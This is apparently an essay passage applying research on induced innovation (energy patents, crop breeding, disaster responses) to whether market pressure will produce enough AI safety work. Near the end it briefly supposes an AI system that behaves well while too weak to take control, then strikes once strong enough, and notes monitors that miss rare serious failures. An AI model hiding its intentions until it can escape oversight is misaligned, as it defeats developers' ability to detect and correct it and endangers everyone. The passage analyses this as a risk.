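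A safeguard can't replace the AI model it is attached to in the way wind power can replace coal. It is more like a filter on a chimney. Acemoglu and colleagues also modeled this case, with one kind of machine and a choice between making it more productive and making it less polluting. Subsidies could still prevent disaster, but they had to be permanent and they slowed growth. Their finding that temporary subsidies can be enough would apply instead to a safer AI design that could eventually do everything the dominant design does. Such a design might lose out today merely because far more people have worked on the dominant one.

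Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, offers a way to calculate how far the market's choice departs from the best one for society. If profit margins are the same for both technologies, then:

best ratio / market ratio = [(1 − τ₂) / (1 − τ₁)]^(σ / (1 − δσ))

The ratios compare the level of technology 2 with that of technology 1. Each τ is the share of a technology's benefit that is cancelled by its harm to others, and δ measures how much past progress in a field makes further progress easier in that field alone. Suppose technology 1 does outside harm worth a fifth of its benefit, technology 2 does none, and δ is 0.25. If the technologies are substitutes with σ = 2, the best ratio for society is 2.4 times the ratio the market produces. If they are complements with σ = 0.5, it is 1.14 times the market ratio. When δσ exceeds 1, there is no stable balance between the two, and research ends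 up in one technology.

So the same externality misdirects research far more when the two technologies are substitutes than when they are complements. Nobody has estimated σ or δ for AI safety. Acemoglu estimated them for industrial automation, medicine and cars and found signs of sizable distortions, though that finding also relies on rough figures for external harm and profit margins.

In his account, profit margins and prestige affect the direction of research, as well as externalities. He argues that medical research leans towards late-stage cures and away from prevention partly because cures carry higher profit margins. He also suggests that AI researchers' admiration for programs that match human performance has drawn effort into automation. Prestige could draw effort into safety work too, but the optimists rely on a different mechanism.

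### Training from human feedback

The hardest case to classify is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant. People pick the better answer from each of many pairs. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Amodei, developed an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017 as safety research. They wanted a way to teach a machine goals that nobody could write down precisely. The method also made a much better product. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model with more than a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns).

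Developers adopted the method without a subsidy, which supports the optimists. However, much of the original work came from people already worried about advanced AI, so Hicks might have called the invention autonomous rather than induced. The market mainly spread and refined the method.

The method also made capable models easier to sell, and a larger market increases the reward for the next advance in capability. In terms of Gan's equation, it added to safety knowledge and probably also made capability rise faster. We can't infer from its popularity which effect on the hazard was larger.

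Human feedback also shares the market's greatest weakness. Raters, much like customers trying out the product, can reward only what they notice, so an answer with a well-hidden flaw may please both. The success of human feedback is therefore good evidence that developers will pay for safety that customers can see. A tougher test would be whether developers adopt a safeguard that protects outsiders but makes the product slightly worse, such as a check that delays every answer by a second.

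## How far energy prices move invention

Human feedback is only one case, and we can't know what developers would have done if customers had cared less about it. Energy provides much better evidence because fuel prices have risen and fallen many times since the 1950s, by different amounts in different countries, and manufacturers and inventors left dated records of what they did next. Economists have used those records to test premise 1, that inventors follow expected profit, and to measure how strongly they respond.

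### Air conditioners in a sales catalogue

In 1999, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins tested Hicks's idea on household appliances in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*. They used old catalogues from Sears, an American retailer, to record the price, capacity and energy use of 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters dating from 1958 to 1993. Catalogues have an advantage over patent records because they list only inventions that somebody brought to market.

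For air conditioners, their basic equation was:

ln(cost) = α + β₁ · ln(energy use) + β₂ · ln(cooling capacity)

Cost is the catalogue price, adjusted for changes in what manufacturers pay for labour, materials and capital. β₁ is negative because a machine that uses less electricity costs more to make. In 1975, a 10 per cent cut in energy use added about 4 per cent to the cost of a room air conditioner. As β₁ moves towards zero, the same cut adds a smaller percentage to the cost, whereas a fall in α over time means that every model is getting cheaper to make.

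Higher energy prices had no statistically significant effect on α for any of the three appliances. They also had no clear effect on β₁ for water heaters, but they did change it for air conditioners. When electricity became 10 per cent more expensive, the extra cost of efficiency in a room air conditioner fell by about a tenth. So prices influenced what engineers improved but didn't make them improve things faster overall.

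Manufacturers can also respond to higher energy prices without inventing anything, by offering more of the efficient models they already know how to build. Newell and colleagues added this response to the others and simulated what would have happened if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 level. By 1993, the average room air conditioner on sale was 30 per cent more efficient than in 1973, and energy prices accounted for 28 per cent of that gain. For central air conditioners, efficiency rose 59 per cent by 1988, and prices accounted for 27 per cent of the gain. Prices and regulation together left 43 per cent of the improvement unexplained for room air conditioners and 62 per cent for central ones. Hicks would have called most of this remainder autonomous, although government-funded research may account for some of it.

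The efficiency of water heaters improved by only 11 per cent, even though the relative price of natural gas had risen 69 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for electricity. Water heaters were much harder to make efficient. In 1975, cutting a water heater's gas use by 10 per cent added about 40 per cent to its cost. A strong incentive may therefore produce little progress if the technical problem is hard enough, and we don't know how hard alignment is.

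Buyers also need to see what they are paying for. Before American law required energy labels on room air conditioners, electricity prices had no measurable effect on the average efficiency of the models on sale. Afterwards, a 10 per cent rise in electricity prices raised average efficiency by nearly 9 per cent. The labels may not explain the whole change, because central air conditioners responded strongly to prices without labels. But the result fits the doubters' view that customers reward only the safety they can observe.

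### American patents and the oil shocks

The elasticity of 0.354 comes from *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002), a study of American patents in 11 technologies from 1970 to 1994. Some of these technologies supply energy, such as solar power, and others save it, such as equipment that reuses waste heat from factories.

Popp measured energy patents as a share of all successful American patent applications, sorted by application year. A raw count would have been misleading because total domestic applications fell from nearly 55,000 in 1971 to under 32,000 in 1985, according to Popp's 1999 draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*. The draft also excludes patents held by government agencies and adjusts for federal spending on energy research, which tended to rise with energy prices.

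The elasticity means that a lasting 10 per cent rise in energy prices eventually leads to about 3.5 per cent more energy patents, with more than half of the increase arriving within five years. Popp gives the mean lag as 3.71 years and the median as 4.86, but appears to have swapped them. With a weight of 0.829 on past prices, the median is ln(0.5)/ln(0.829) = 3.7 years and the mean is 0.829/0.171 = 4.85 years.

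Solar patents grew far faster than the elasticity would suggest. Inventors applied for 10 solar patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975. The Arab oil embargo only began in October 1973, so part of that year's increase probably came before it. At an elasticity of 0.354, energy prices would have had to rise about 6,000-fold to produce the 22-fold increase from 1972 to 1975. But the estimate is an average across technologies, and solar power started from almost nothing. Some other technologies, such as fuel cells, showed no jump during the energy crises.

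Solar is the most encouraging precedent for the hope that AI safety research will take off when people become alarmed, because it was a tiny field that grew enormously within three years. But the boom in energy patents ended early.

### Why patenting peaked before prices

Energy prices rose until 1981, but patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s. If each dollar of research had continued to produce as much as before, patenting should not have fallen before prices did. Popp argues that each improvement made the next one harder to find, so the return to further research fell even as energy became more expensive.

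To test this, Popp needed to measure how useful existing knowledge was to the next inventor. American patents cite the earlier patents they build on, and an examiner checks the list. Frequent citations suggest that a patent was useful to later inventors. Popp therefore built a stock of knowledge for each technology, counting a patent more heavily if later ones were more likely to cite it. He used the probability of a citation instead of the number of citations because a patent collects more citations when more patents follow it.

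Newer energy patents were less likely to be cited than older ones, which suggests that the quality of knowledge was falling. That quality also strongly affected how much people invented. When Popp replaced the knowledge stock with a simple time trend, higher energy prices appeared to reduce energy patenting. Research had been most intense when prices were high, so the best ideas ran short at the same time, and the time trend could not separate the effect of prices from the effect of having fewer good ideas left.

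Two other explanations seem weaker than Popp's. Political support for energy research might have faded, but Popp points out in his draft that patenting fell during the Carter presidency, when support was at its highest. Inventors might also have guessed that oil would become cheaper and stopped early, but that wouldn't explain why later patents were less likely to attract citations.

The 0.354 estimate therefore describes how inventors respond when the quality of existing knowledge stays constant. In an actual boom that quality falls, so the response is smaller or doesn't last. This also qualifies the theory of path dependence, because energy inventors built on good earlier work but could also exhaust a field by working on it too hard.

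The decline need not be permanent. Popp found that returns varied with the quality of recent work instead of falling steadily, so a breakthrough can make a field productive again. AI safety may have an advantage over energy here, since each new kind of model gives researchers new things to study, though it also gives them new problems to solve.

In another study, of 13 energy-intensive American industries, Popp estimated that new technology produced only about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise. The rest came from firms using less energy with the technology they already had.

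### Carmakers that face different fuel prices

American inventors all lived through the same oil shocks, so an estimate based on national totals could also reflect anything else that happened in those years, such as a recession. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) raise this objection to Popp's work and avoid the problem by comparing companies that faced different prices in the same year.

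They studied car industry patents, classing those for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean" and those for the internal combustion engine as "dirty". To screen out trivial inventions, they counted only those whose owners had sought patents in the United States, Europe and Japan. That left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty inventions between 1978 and 2005, belonging to 3,423 companies and individuals.

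Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because taxes do, and carmakers sell in different places. Aghion and colleagues calculated an average fuel price for each firm, weighting countries by how many patents the firm had taken out there before 1986. They assumed that firms seek patents where they expect to sell. For a firm with 20 American patents and 10 Japanese ones, the American price would have a weight of two-thirds, ignoring an adjustment for the size of each economy. If fuel prices rose 15 per cent in America alone, this firm's average would rise about 10 per cent, while the average for a firm with patents only in Japan would stay the same. Because the weights come from earlier years, the inventions under study can't have influenced them.

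A 2012 working paper by Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues reports that a 10 per cent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. The published version, which has the same title, also finds that firms shift from dirty to clean invention when fuel costs more.

Applied to all the patents in the data, those percentages would mean about 620 more clean inventions and 1,100 fewer dirty ones. The loss is larger because dirty patents were so much more common. Higher fuel prices would thus have made invention cleaner but reduced the total. As with the air conditioners, higher prices changed the direction of research but did not speed it up.

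Some patents in the dirty group cover ways to make combustion engines burn less fuel. Aghion and colleagues call these patents "grey" and analyse them separately. A 10 per cent rise in the fuel price was associated with only about 3 per cent more grey patents. Higher fuel prices make efficient engines more valuable, but they also lead some buyers to abandon combustion engines, which shrinks the market for improvements to them.

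A firm's own patent history also mattered a good deal. Firms with 10 per cent more past dirty patents went on to file 5.6 per cent more dirty patents and only 1.4 per cent more clean ones. Firms also tended to file 2.7 per cent more clean patents if other firms in the places where their inventors worked had a 10 per cent larger stock of clean patents. The model of Acemoglu and colleagues predicts these self-reinforcing effects. However, a dirty past did not prevent firms from inventing clean technology, as these firms invented more of both kinds than firms with little patent history.

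### Price changes that people expect to last

The car industry might be unusual, since fuel is a large part of the cost of driving. In *The Impact of Energy Prices on Green Innovation*, Ley, Stucki and Woerter (2016) studied all of manufacturing, divided into 10 industries, in 18 rich countries from 1980 to 2009. These countries produce more than 95 per cent of the world's green patents. Each industry uses a different mix of fuels, so energy costs can rise for one industry but not for another in the same country. By comparing industries, they could control for anything that affected a whole country in a given year, such as a recession.

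They found that a 10 per cent rise in an industry's average energy price over the previous five years led to 3.4 per cent more green patents. The ratio of green to other patents rose by 4.8 per cent, which suggests that other patents fell slightly. Their definition of green includes general environmental management, which has less to do with energy costs, so the effect would probably be larger for energy technology alone. Their estimate is still close to Popp's, although the countries, years and method all differ.

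The effect also grew with the time allowed between the price change and the patents. Slow research is part of the reason, but inventors may also wait to see whether a price rise will last.

*Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh 2021; revised version published 2025) gives a more direct reason to think so. They studied car patents from 2000 to 2016 and separated the tax on fuel from its pre-tax price. Fuel taxes seemed to encourage clean patents, but the pre-tax price did not. A carmaker can expect a fuel tax to stay much the same for years, but the oil price may fall before a new engine is ready. Emission standards, which governments announce years in advance, had the most reliable effect.

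Rozendaal and Vollebergh's results partly contradict those of Aghion and colleagues, who combined the price and the tax in their main estimates. The two studies agree that taxes matter, because Aghion and colleagues also found that their results held for fuel taxes alone. They disagree more about dirty patents, which Rozendaal and Vollebergh found were reduced by a higher pre-tax price, but found no evidence that taxes or standards reduced them. The evidence that clean research increases is therefore stronger than the evidence that it displaces dirty research.

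Alarm about AI may rise and fall like the oil price rather than last like a tax. A serious accident could persuade a developer to assign people to safety for six months, but only a lasting increase in its expected losses, or a rule it expected to stay in force, would justify a five-year research programme.

### Who does the extra inventing

Patents in a field can rise because new inventors join it or because existing ones patent more. To distinguish between the two, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) followed individual inventors in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*. Their study, published in a journal in 2025, covers 948,570 people with at least one patent application in electricity generation. They class renewable and nuclear power as clean, burning fossil fuels as dirty, and more efficient combustion and power from biomass and waste as grey.

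Most of these inventors patent in either clean energy or grey and dirty energy, but not both. Between 1990 and 2019, about 30 per cent of those active in a typical year had recently patented only in clean energy, 60 per cent only in grey or dirty energy, and around 10 per cent in both. Inventors whose earlier patents were all in grey or dirty technology produced 4 per cent of clean inventions.

Newcomers nevertheless produced more than half of clean inventions. About 32 per cent came from people who had never patented before and 19 per cent from people who had patented outside energy.

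To measure the response, Dugoua and Gerarden used the price of natural gas, the main competitor of clean electricity. They assigned each inventor a gas price based on the countries where the inventor's employer took out patents. When the gas price rose by 10 per cent, the average inventor already active in clean energy produced about 5 per cent more clean patents. The response of newcomers was weaker and less certain. The number of people filing their first patent of any kind rose by 2.6 per cent, and the number moving from grey or dirty energy rose by 1.7 per cent. Inventors from outside energy showed no clear response.

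They then calculated what would happen if governments charged $51 for each tonne of carbon dioxide, which was the American government's estimate of the damage a tonne does. Gas would become about 71 per cent dearer. Over ten years, inventors would produce 34 per cent more clean patents than otherwise, with the extra patents coming from these groups:

| Source of the extra clean patents | Share |
|---|---|
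| Inventors already active in clean energy | 80.7% |
| People who had never patented before | 14.5% |
| Inventors from grey or dirty energy | 3.6% |
| Inventors from outside energy | 1.2% |

Existing specialists produce less than half of clean patents in normal times, but four-fifths of the additional patents that follow a rise in energy prices. The exact share depends on how quickly one expects newcomers to react. When Dugoua and Gerarden allowed for three years of past prices instead of one, the response of first-time inventors to a 10 per cent rise in gas prices more than doubled, to about 6 per cent. Existing specialists still supplied the largest part of the increase.

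The study also includes a natural experiment. Around 2009, new drilling methods made gas much cheaper in the United States and Canada, but there was no such fall elsewhere for years because gas is hard to ship. Clean patenting declined after about 2010, and the difference in prices between regions helps to show how much of a decline cheap gas can cause. Using only this price change, Dugoua and Gerarden again found that a 10 per cent difference in the gas price changed clean patents by about 5 per cent. The effect was nearly 10 per cent when they gave more weight to frequently cited patents. They suggest that a lasting price change matters most for risky, ambitious research, which takes longest to earn a return.

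AI safety research has few specialists. If 1,000 people work on a safety problem and rising danger leads them to produce 40 per cent more, the world gains as much research as 400 more people would have done, however many engineers work on capabilities. Gan's condition for keeping the hazard level depends on how much safety knowledge researchers add each year, so a large percentage increase in a very small field may not be enough.

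The comparison with energy is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI researchers can probably move into safety work more easily than energy inventors can change fields. An expert on gas turbines knows little about solar cells, but someone who trains language models to write code already has many of the skills needed to train them to refuse dangerous requests. AI agents could probably switch even more easily. Whether they and the researchers do so depends on what their employers ask of them. Dugoua and Gerarden similarly assume that firms notice prices and direct inventors' work.

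### What the estimates imply for keeping pace

Premise 1 is well supported. Studies of different countries, periods and technologies, using different methods, find that inventors respond when energy becomes more expensive. Their estimates of the size of the response differ, which matters for premise 3, that the response is large and fast enough. The table below applies each elasticity to AI safety, using the simple rule that safety effort rises with the expected harm the developer would bear.

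| Estimate | Elasticity | Safety effort if the pressure doubles | Pressure needed to double safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues, fuel-saving combustion engines | 0.28 | 1.21 times | 12 times |
| Ley and colleagues, green patents in manufacturing | 0.34 | 1.27 times | 7.7 times |
| Popp, American energy patents | 0.35 | 1.28 times | 7.1 times |
| Dugoua and Gerarden, clean patents per active inventor | 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
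| Aghion and colleagues, clean cars | 0.97 | 1.96 times | 2 times |

For most AI safety work, the relevant elasticity is probably around 0.3, or perhaps 0.5 if developers expect the pressure to last. A safeguard is added to an existing AI model, so it is closer to a fuel-saving part in a combustion engine than to an electric car. The figure for clean cars is the highest because an electric car replaces a petrol car, so higher petrol prices enlarge its market. That figure would suit a safer kind of AI that could take over the whole market from the present kind.

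An elasticity below 1 doesn't refute premise 3. If each halving took the same amount of effort, the hazard would eventually level off at any of these elasticities, though how high it climbed first would differ. If the raw danger grew twice as fast, the hazard would level off 2 to 12 times as high, depending on the elasticity (last column of the table).

Popp's evidence on diminishing returns is a bigger problem for the premise. Suppose each halving of the hazard takes 20 per cent more effort than the one before. The 20 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it for AI safety. The hazard would then never level off, because developers would increase their effort only in response to a rising hazard. Eventually, each doubling of the raw danger would raise the hazard by about 34 per cent with Popp's elasticity and by 16 per cent with the elasticity for clean cars. After ten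 doublings, the raw danger would be about a thousand times as great. Safety research would have offset most of that increase, but the hazard would still be 19 times as great with Popp's elasticity and 4 times as great with the one for clean cars.

These calculations extrapolate far beyond the price changes in the energy studies. The relative price of electricity in the appliance study was never more than about 35 per cent above its lowest level, and even the gas price in Dugoua and Gerarden's carbon calculation rises by only 71 per cent. They warn that they may overstate the response to a large price change if additional inventions become harder to produce or additional inventors harder to find. The solar boom suggests that a small field can sometimes do much better. But a developer facing ten times the pressure would be well outside the range studied, and the elasticity could be quite different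 there.

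## Whether damage alone brings forth protection

The energy studies test the claim about AI only indirectly, because they measure how inventors respond to prices rather than to danger. Studies of heat, soil erosion, earthquakes and radiation accidents test it more closely, because they examine whether inventors responded when the danger itself rose.

### Hotter fields and new seeds

Moscona and Sastry, who modelled a seed company's choices, also measured how much more damaging heat each of 69 American crops had faced since the 1950s. They took the highest temperature at which each crop grows well from a United Nations database (33°C for soybeans and 36°C for cotton, for example), then counted "degree days" above that limit. A week at a constant 35°C counts as 14 degree days for soybeans, two for each day, and none for cotton. To get a national figure for each crop, they averaged over the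 counties that grew it, weighting each county by how much it had planted in 1959. Because these weights are fixed, farmers who later moved a crop away from the heat can't have affected the measure.

They measured new technology with the US Department of Agriculture's list of seed varieties, obtained through a freedom of information request. Breeders released more new varieties of the crops whose exposure to extreme heat had risen more. For the average crop, the additional heat led to about 20 per cent more new varieties.

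The crops most exposed to warming after 1980 had received no extra varieties between 1950 and 1980, which suggests that breeders didn't already favour them. Patents that mentioned heat, drought or climate also increased for the more exposed crops, while other farming patents showed no significant change. Most of the response came from private companies, and public bodies and universities responded less, if at all. The response was stronger for widely planted crops, which have more buyers.

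Fitzgerald (2024) reanalysed the same data in *The Problems with Poor Proxies* and doubted that heat was the cause. Many of the hottest counties are on the coasts, where land is expensive and farmers grow valuable crops that would attract breeders in any climate. A few crops also dominate the data, and five account for half of the climate-related patents. When Fitzgerald left out the leading crops, the effect of heat on new varieties shrank by 12 to 35 per cent but remained statistically significant. The effect on climate-related patents fell by more than half and was no longer significant.

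The evidence that heat redirected breeding holds up fairly well against the objection that valuable crops had attracted more breeders all along. If that were the explanation, the varieties released before 1980 should have shown the same pattern, and they did not. The evidence from patents is weaker.

Breeders responded to the heat in the decade it occurred and kept responding in the next. Because the data come in ten-year blocks, they can't show whether breeders took two years to respond or eight. Moscona and Sastry found no sign that breeders acted before the heat arrived, although scientists had been forecasting warming for much of the period.

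### How much damage the new seeds prevented

The argument about AI needs premise 4, that money and effort turn into real protection, because more research doesn't necessarily mean more protection. Moscona and Sastry tested the equivalent premise for farming using farmland prices. Land that can no longer grow a good crop loses value, so its price reflects how much harm farmers expect from heat.

They did not measure which seeds each county's farmers had planted. They reasoned that a county would have better seeds available if its crops had suffered a lot of heat in other counties, since that heat would have attracted breeders. They called this "innovation exposure" and estimated an equation of roughly this form:

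ln(land value) = β · local heat + γ · innovation exposure + φ · (local heat × innovation exposure)

β is negative, because heat lowers the value of land. If φ is positive, heat does less harm in counties with greater innovation exposure. Moscona and Sastry found that it was. One more degree day a year lowered land values by 0.015 per cent in a county at the 25th percentile of innovation exposure, and by only 0.003 per cent in a county at the 75th.

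From this they calculated that innovation had offset 19.9 per cent of the potential loss from extreme heat since 1960, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15.3 to 24.5 per cent. For a middling scenario of future warming, they projected that it would offset 15.1 per cent of the damage by 2050 and 13.0 per cent by 2100. They also give the protection as a share of the value of all American farmland, which makes it possible to work out the losses that remain:

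| Period | Loss without innovation (share of land value) | Prevented by innovation | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1960 | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Projected to 2050 | 12.6% | 1.9% | 10.7% |
| Projected to 2100 | 21.5% | 2.8% | 18.7% |

In these projections, the protection from breeders' work grows by about two-thirds, but the remaining loss almost triples. Sastry said in Harvard's *Can Tech Save Us From Worst of Climate Change Effects?* that "twenty percent is far from 0 percent". Moscona said in the same article that the data seemed inconsistent with the idea that technology could fully make up for climate change, even in a rich country.

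### Whether the measure captured innovation at all

Fitzgerald's main criticism is that "innovation exposure" measures only heat in other counties and includes no data on seeds or patents. Hot decades tend to be hot across whole regions, so temperatures elsewhere closely follow a county's own. On average, one more unit of heat elsewhere went with 0.994 more units of local heat. The equation therefore comes close to multiplying local heat by itself.

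This matters because the first degree days of heat do most of the harm. Suppose the first 100 destroy 60 per cent of a crop's value and the next 100 destroy another 20 per cent, because there is less left to lose. Additional heat would then do less harm in the hottest counties even if nobody had bred a better seed. The estimate of φ would be positive, and an economist could mistake the flattening damage curve for protection. Fitzgerald replaced innovation exposure with the square of local heat and got the same pattern of signs in all seven versions of the equation.

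Moscona and Sastry anticipated this objection and checked that their result held when they added squared heat to the equation. Fitzgerald repeated the check. Six of the seven estimates were smaller than in the published version, but all seven were still positive and statistically significant. Fitzgerald then argued that the check should also include a term that multiplies squared heat by innovation exposure. With that term, four of the five estimates that compare the 1950s with the 2010s were no longer statistically significant, though the two that use every decade became larger. So the flattening curve probably explains part of the apparent protection, but it is hard to say how much.

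Fitzgerald also measured innovation directly, by counting the new varieties or climate-related patents for the crops each county grows. None of the estimates of protection differed significantly from zero. On a common scale, each estimate was at least 99.8 per cent lower than Moscona and Sastry's. Some were slightly negative, meaning that heat did a little more harm where there had been more innovation.

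The direct counts also have two problems. Breeders develop many varieties for taste, yield or disease resistance, and these may do nothing against heat. Breeders may also work hardest on the crops in most trouble, which would make innovation look useless even if it helped, because the crops with the most innovation would also be the ones doing worst. Fitzgerald responds to the first problem by noting that the patent count includes only climate-related patents and gives much the same result.

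To deal with both, Fitzgerald also used only the part of innovation that heat elsewhere could predict. The estimates of protection then shrank by less, but still by at least 62 per cent with varieties and 45 per cent with patents. None was statistically significant, but they were too imprecise to rule out a moderate amount of protection. The F-statistic, which measures how well heat predicted innovation, was never above 7.6, and economists usually want at least 10.

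Moscona and Sastry published a *Response to Fitzgerald* (2024) through the same institute. Fitzgerald kept the conclusion in a later summary but gave the reduction as at least 99.2 per cent.

The confidence interval of 15.3 to 24.5 per cent is much too narrow, because it leaves out the uncertainty about whether the measure captures innovation. Induced breeding may have prevented a fifth of the damage or hardly any of it. We would have a similar doubt about whether a count of AI safety papers captures safety innovation.

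### Earthquakes, dust storms and medical scanners

Studies of other disasters also show that danger can redirect research. Miao and Popp (2014), in *Necessity as the Mother of Invention*, compared countries' losses from floods, droughts and earthquakes with their later patents for technology that protects against each. A country with good flood defences loses less in a flood and may also have many flood engineers, which would distort the comparison, so Miao and Popp used physical measurements of each hazard's severity to isolate the losses that nature had caused. They found that disasters led to more protective inventions, though the size of the response varied with the type of disaster and technology. Hu, Lei and colleagues (2018), in *Disaster-mitigating and general innovative responses to climate disasters*, found a similar increase in Chinese provinces between 2005 and 2013.

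The American Dust Bowl of the 1930s, when wind stripped the soil from much of the Great Plains, is a more extreme case. Moscona (2025), in *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention*, combined maps of erosion with records of where farmers had grown each crop. Inventors turned strongly towards the crops that had suffered most, and the shift lasted. For those crops, they favoured chemical, biological and planting technologies that could directly reduce the losses. Moscona also found that erosion did less harm to land values and farm revenue in counties more exposed to this innovation. That result relies on much the same idea as the heat study, a county's exposure to induced innovation, so it adds only limited support for the claim that such research protects people.

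Covid-19 is the best example of a fast response. Drug companies produced several effective vaccines in record time, and Clancy notes in *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* that the share of American patent applications related to remote work also jumped. But vaccine developers had unusual advantages. Governments promised to buy doses before the trials had finished, and scientists had already spent years studying related viruses.

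The harm in farming and disasters is plain to see, but *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines a danger that is mostly invisible. In October 2009, American regulators announced that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients about eight times the intended dose of radiation during CT scans, which use X-rays to image the inside of the body. Similar accidents elsewhere came to light, and newspapers covered them heavily. Galasso and Luo compared patents and newly cleared products for radiation scanners with those for medical technologies that the scare did not affect. After the scare, manufacturers developed more technology to reduce the radiation risk and released more new products.

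The scanners resemble AI in that their danger can be hidden. Radiation can cause cancer decades later, and a patient can't see or feel the dose. The overdoses became known because some patients lost their hair, and manufacturers then worked on reducing doses without waiting to count the cancers. Work on a hidden danger can therefore start earlier if the danger also has a visible symptom.

### Who suffers and who pays

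In most of these cases, the victims bought protection themselves, as the farmers did, or someone bought it for them. A patient doesn't buy the scanner, but the hospital that does has to think about frightened patients, lawsuits and regulators. Perhaps danger spurs protective inventions only when the people it threatens, or someone buying for them, can pay.

If so, danger to people with little money, or in markets that inventors don't serve, should attract less research, and it does. Moscona and Sastry found that extreme heat outside the United States had essentially no effect on American crop breeding. Miao and Popp found that inventors did not respond to droughts and earthquakes in other countries. Moscona (2023) reported that crop pests and diseases present in the United States had attracted an average of 57.2 patents each worldwide, against 11.1 for those that were not. Among pests and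 diseases found in only one country, the average was 42.1 patents if the country was the United States, 1.9 if it was India and 1.0 if it was Brazil.

India has far more farmers than the United States, so the number of people in danger can't explain the difference. Money may not fully explain it either, because many of the world's plant scientists work in America, where they can collect local pests more easily and have good reason to apply for patents. It is hard to tell from such studies whether inventors respond to customers or to local conditions.

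Long and Wang (2026), in *From Heat to High-Tech*, separated the effect of heat where Chinese companies are located from the effect of heat where their customers are. The two can differ, since a firm in a cool city may sell air conditioners to a hot one. Long and Wang matched each patent's text to a product and calculated how much heat there had been where people bought it. Heat in the customers' locations raised patents for adaptation, such as better cooling, by 8.62 per cent. Heat at the firm's own location had little to do with its climate-related patents. This is the clearest evidence that danger influences inventors through its effect on their customers.

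The same study also contains the best evidence against a strict version of the idea. Heat raised patents for mitigation, such as ways to cut carbon emissions, by 10.68 per cent, slightly more than it raised patents for adaptation. Yet the buyer of a mitigation technology gets very little of the protection that lower emissions bring. Long and Wang attribute part of the increase to local governments, which tightened their climate policies in places that had suffered more heat. Firms under stricter rules were more likely to invest in mitigation, so the victims didn't have to pay for the protection themselves.

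Some inventors also respond to damage when neither customers nor regulations require it. Keding and Ritterrath (2025), in *Inventors' Personal Experience of Natural Disasters and Green Innovation*, matched French and German inventors to records of natural disasters. Inventors personally affected by a disaster later produced 8.2 per cent more green patents, mainly for technology that reduces emissions, and no fewer patents of other kinds. Shah expected something similar of AI researchers, who don't want to build a system that kills them, but the effect on inventors was modest and came after they had lived through a disaster.

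Demand for AI safety also depends on whether the protection benefits the buyer even if others don't buy it. Heat-resistant seed works on one farm even if all the neighbours plant something else. Similarly, a company benefits from paying for an AI agent that is less likely to delete its database, whatever other companies use. A loss of human control over AI would harm every customer too, but a customer who buys a safer model remains exposed to the models everyone else uses. Customers might therefore have little reason to pay for protection against it, even if all the victims were customers.

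### Clean energy after 2010

Climate change has the same difficulty. Everyone who buys electricity is exposed to the warming climate, but choosing a cleaner supplier does almost nothing to protect the buyer. Danger alone does not seem to be enough to attract inventors to clean energy. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose from about 390 parts per million in 2010 to about 414 in 2020, but for much of that decade inventors filed fewer clean-energy patents than at the peak around 2010.

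One reason is the cheap shale gas that new drilling methods brought to North America, as Dugoua and Gerarden's comparison of regions showed. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Lint Barrage and David Hémous modelled the consequences in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (2023). In their model, cheap gas at first reduces emissions, because power companies burn it instead of coal, which is dirtier. But it also makes clean energy less profitable, so researchers leave the field. Without enough policy to counter this, the switch to clean energy comes later or never, and emissions end up higher than they would have been without the gas.

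Climate danger may still have encouraged inventors, since without it clean patents might have fallen further. European governments were also cutting their solar subsidies, and solar panels kept getting much cheaper as manufacturers built larger factories, which patents don't measure. But any effect the growing danger had was too weak to outweigh changes in prices and subsidies.

Gas also shows how a partial remedy can hold back a better one. A developer might install a monitor that catches most of the failures its customers complain about. The customers would be safer and stop complaining, but the company would have less commercial reason to find out why the model misbehaves. If the monitor couldn't catch the rare, serious failures, the company might have been safer in the long run had the complaints continued.

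### When the first disaster may be the last

All of these studies depend on people having survived the danger. Moscona and Sastry could estimate how breeders responded to heat because some crops were exposed to more of it than others and the breeders were still there afterwards. A single catastrophe that affected everyone would leave no comparison group and perhaps no inventors. Economists can't estimate the response to such a catastrophe in advance by studying more droughts.

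Timing is a bigger worry. Breeders responded after the heat came, earthquake engineers after earthquakes, and scanner manufacturers after patients had received overdoses. Responding afterward is good enough for a harm that will happen again. If the first instance is irreversible, only research done beforehand can help, and there is no sign in the farming data that breeders acted before the heat came.

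Smaller accidents might give people the warning they need, as Shah expects. That depends on how many accidents it takes to learn enough, and how likely each one is to be irreversible. Suppose that every AI accident prompts developers to make a fix that halves the rate of future accidents. After seven accidents, the rate would be less than a hundredth of what it was. If each accident had a 1 per cent chance of being irreversible, the world would have a 93 per cent chance of getting through all seven. If each had a 10 per cent chance, the world's chance of getting through would fall to 48 per cent.

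The calculation generously assumes that fixing small failures also prevents large ones. A similar assumption is reasonable in crop breeding, because seed that survives a hot week has at least some of the traits it needs to survive a hot month. But an AI system that could tell it was too weak to take control might behave well until it was strong enough. Developers could then fix every failure they saw and still know very little about the failure they most needed to prevent.

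## Why markets under-supply mitigation, and what regulation added

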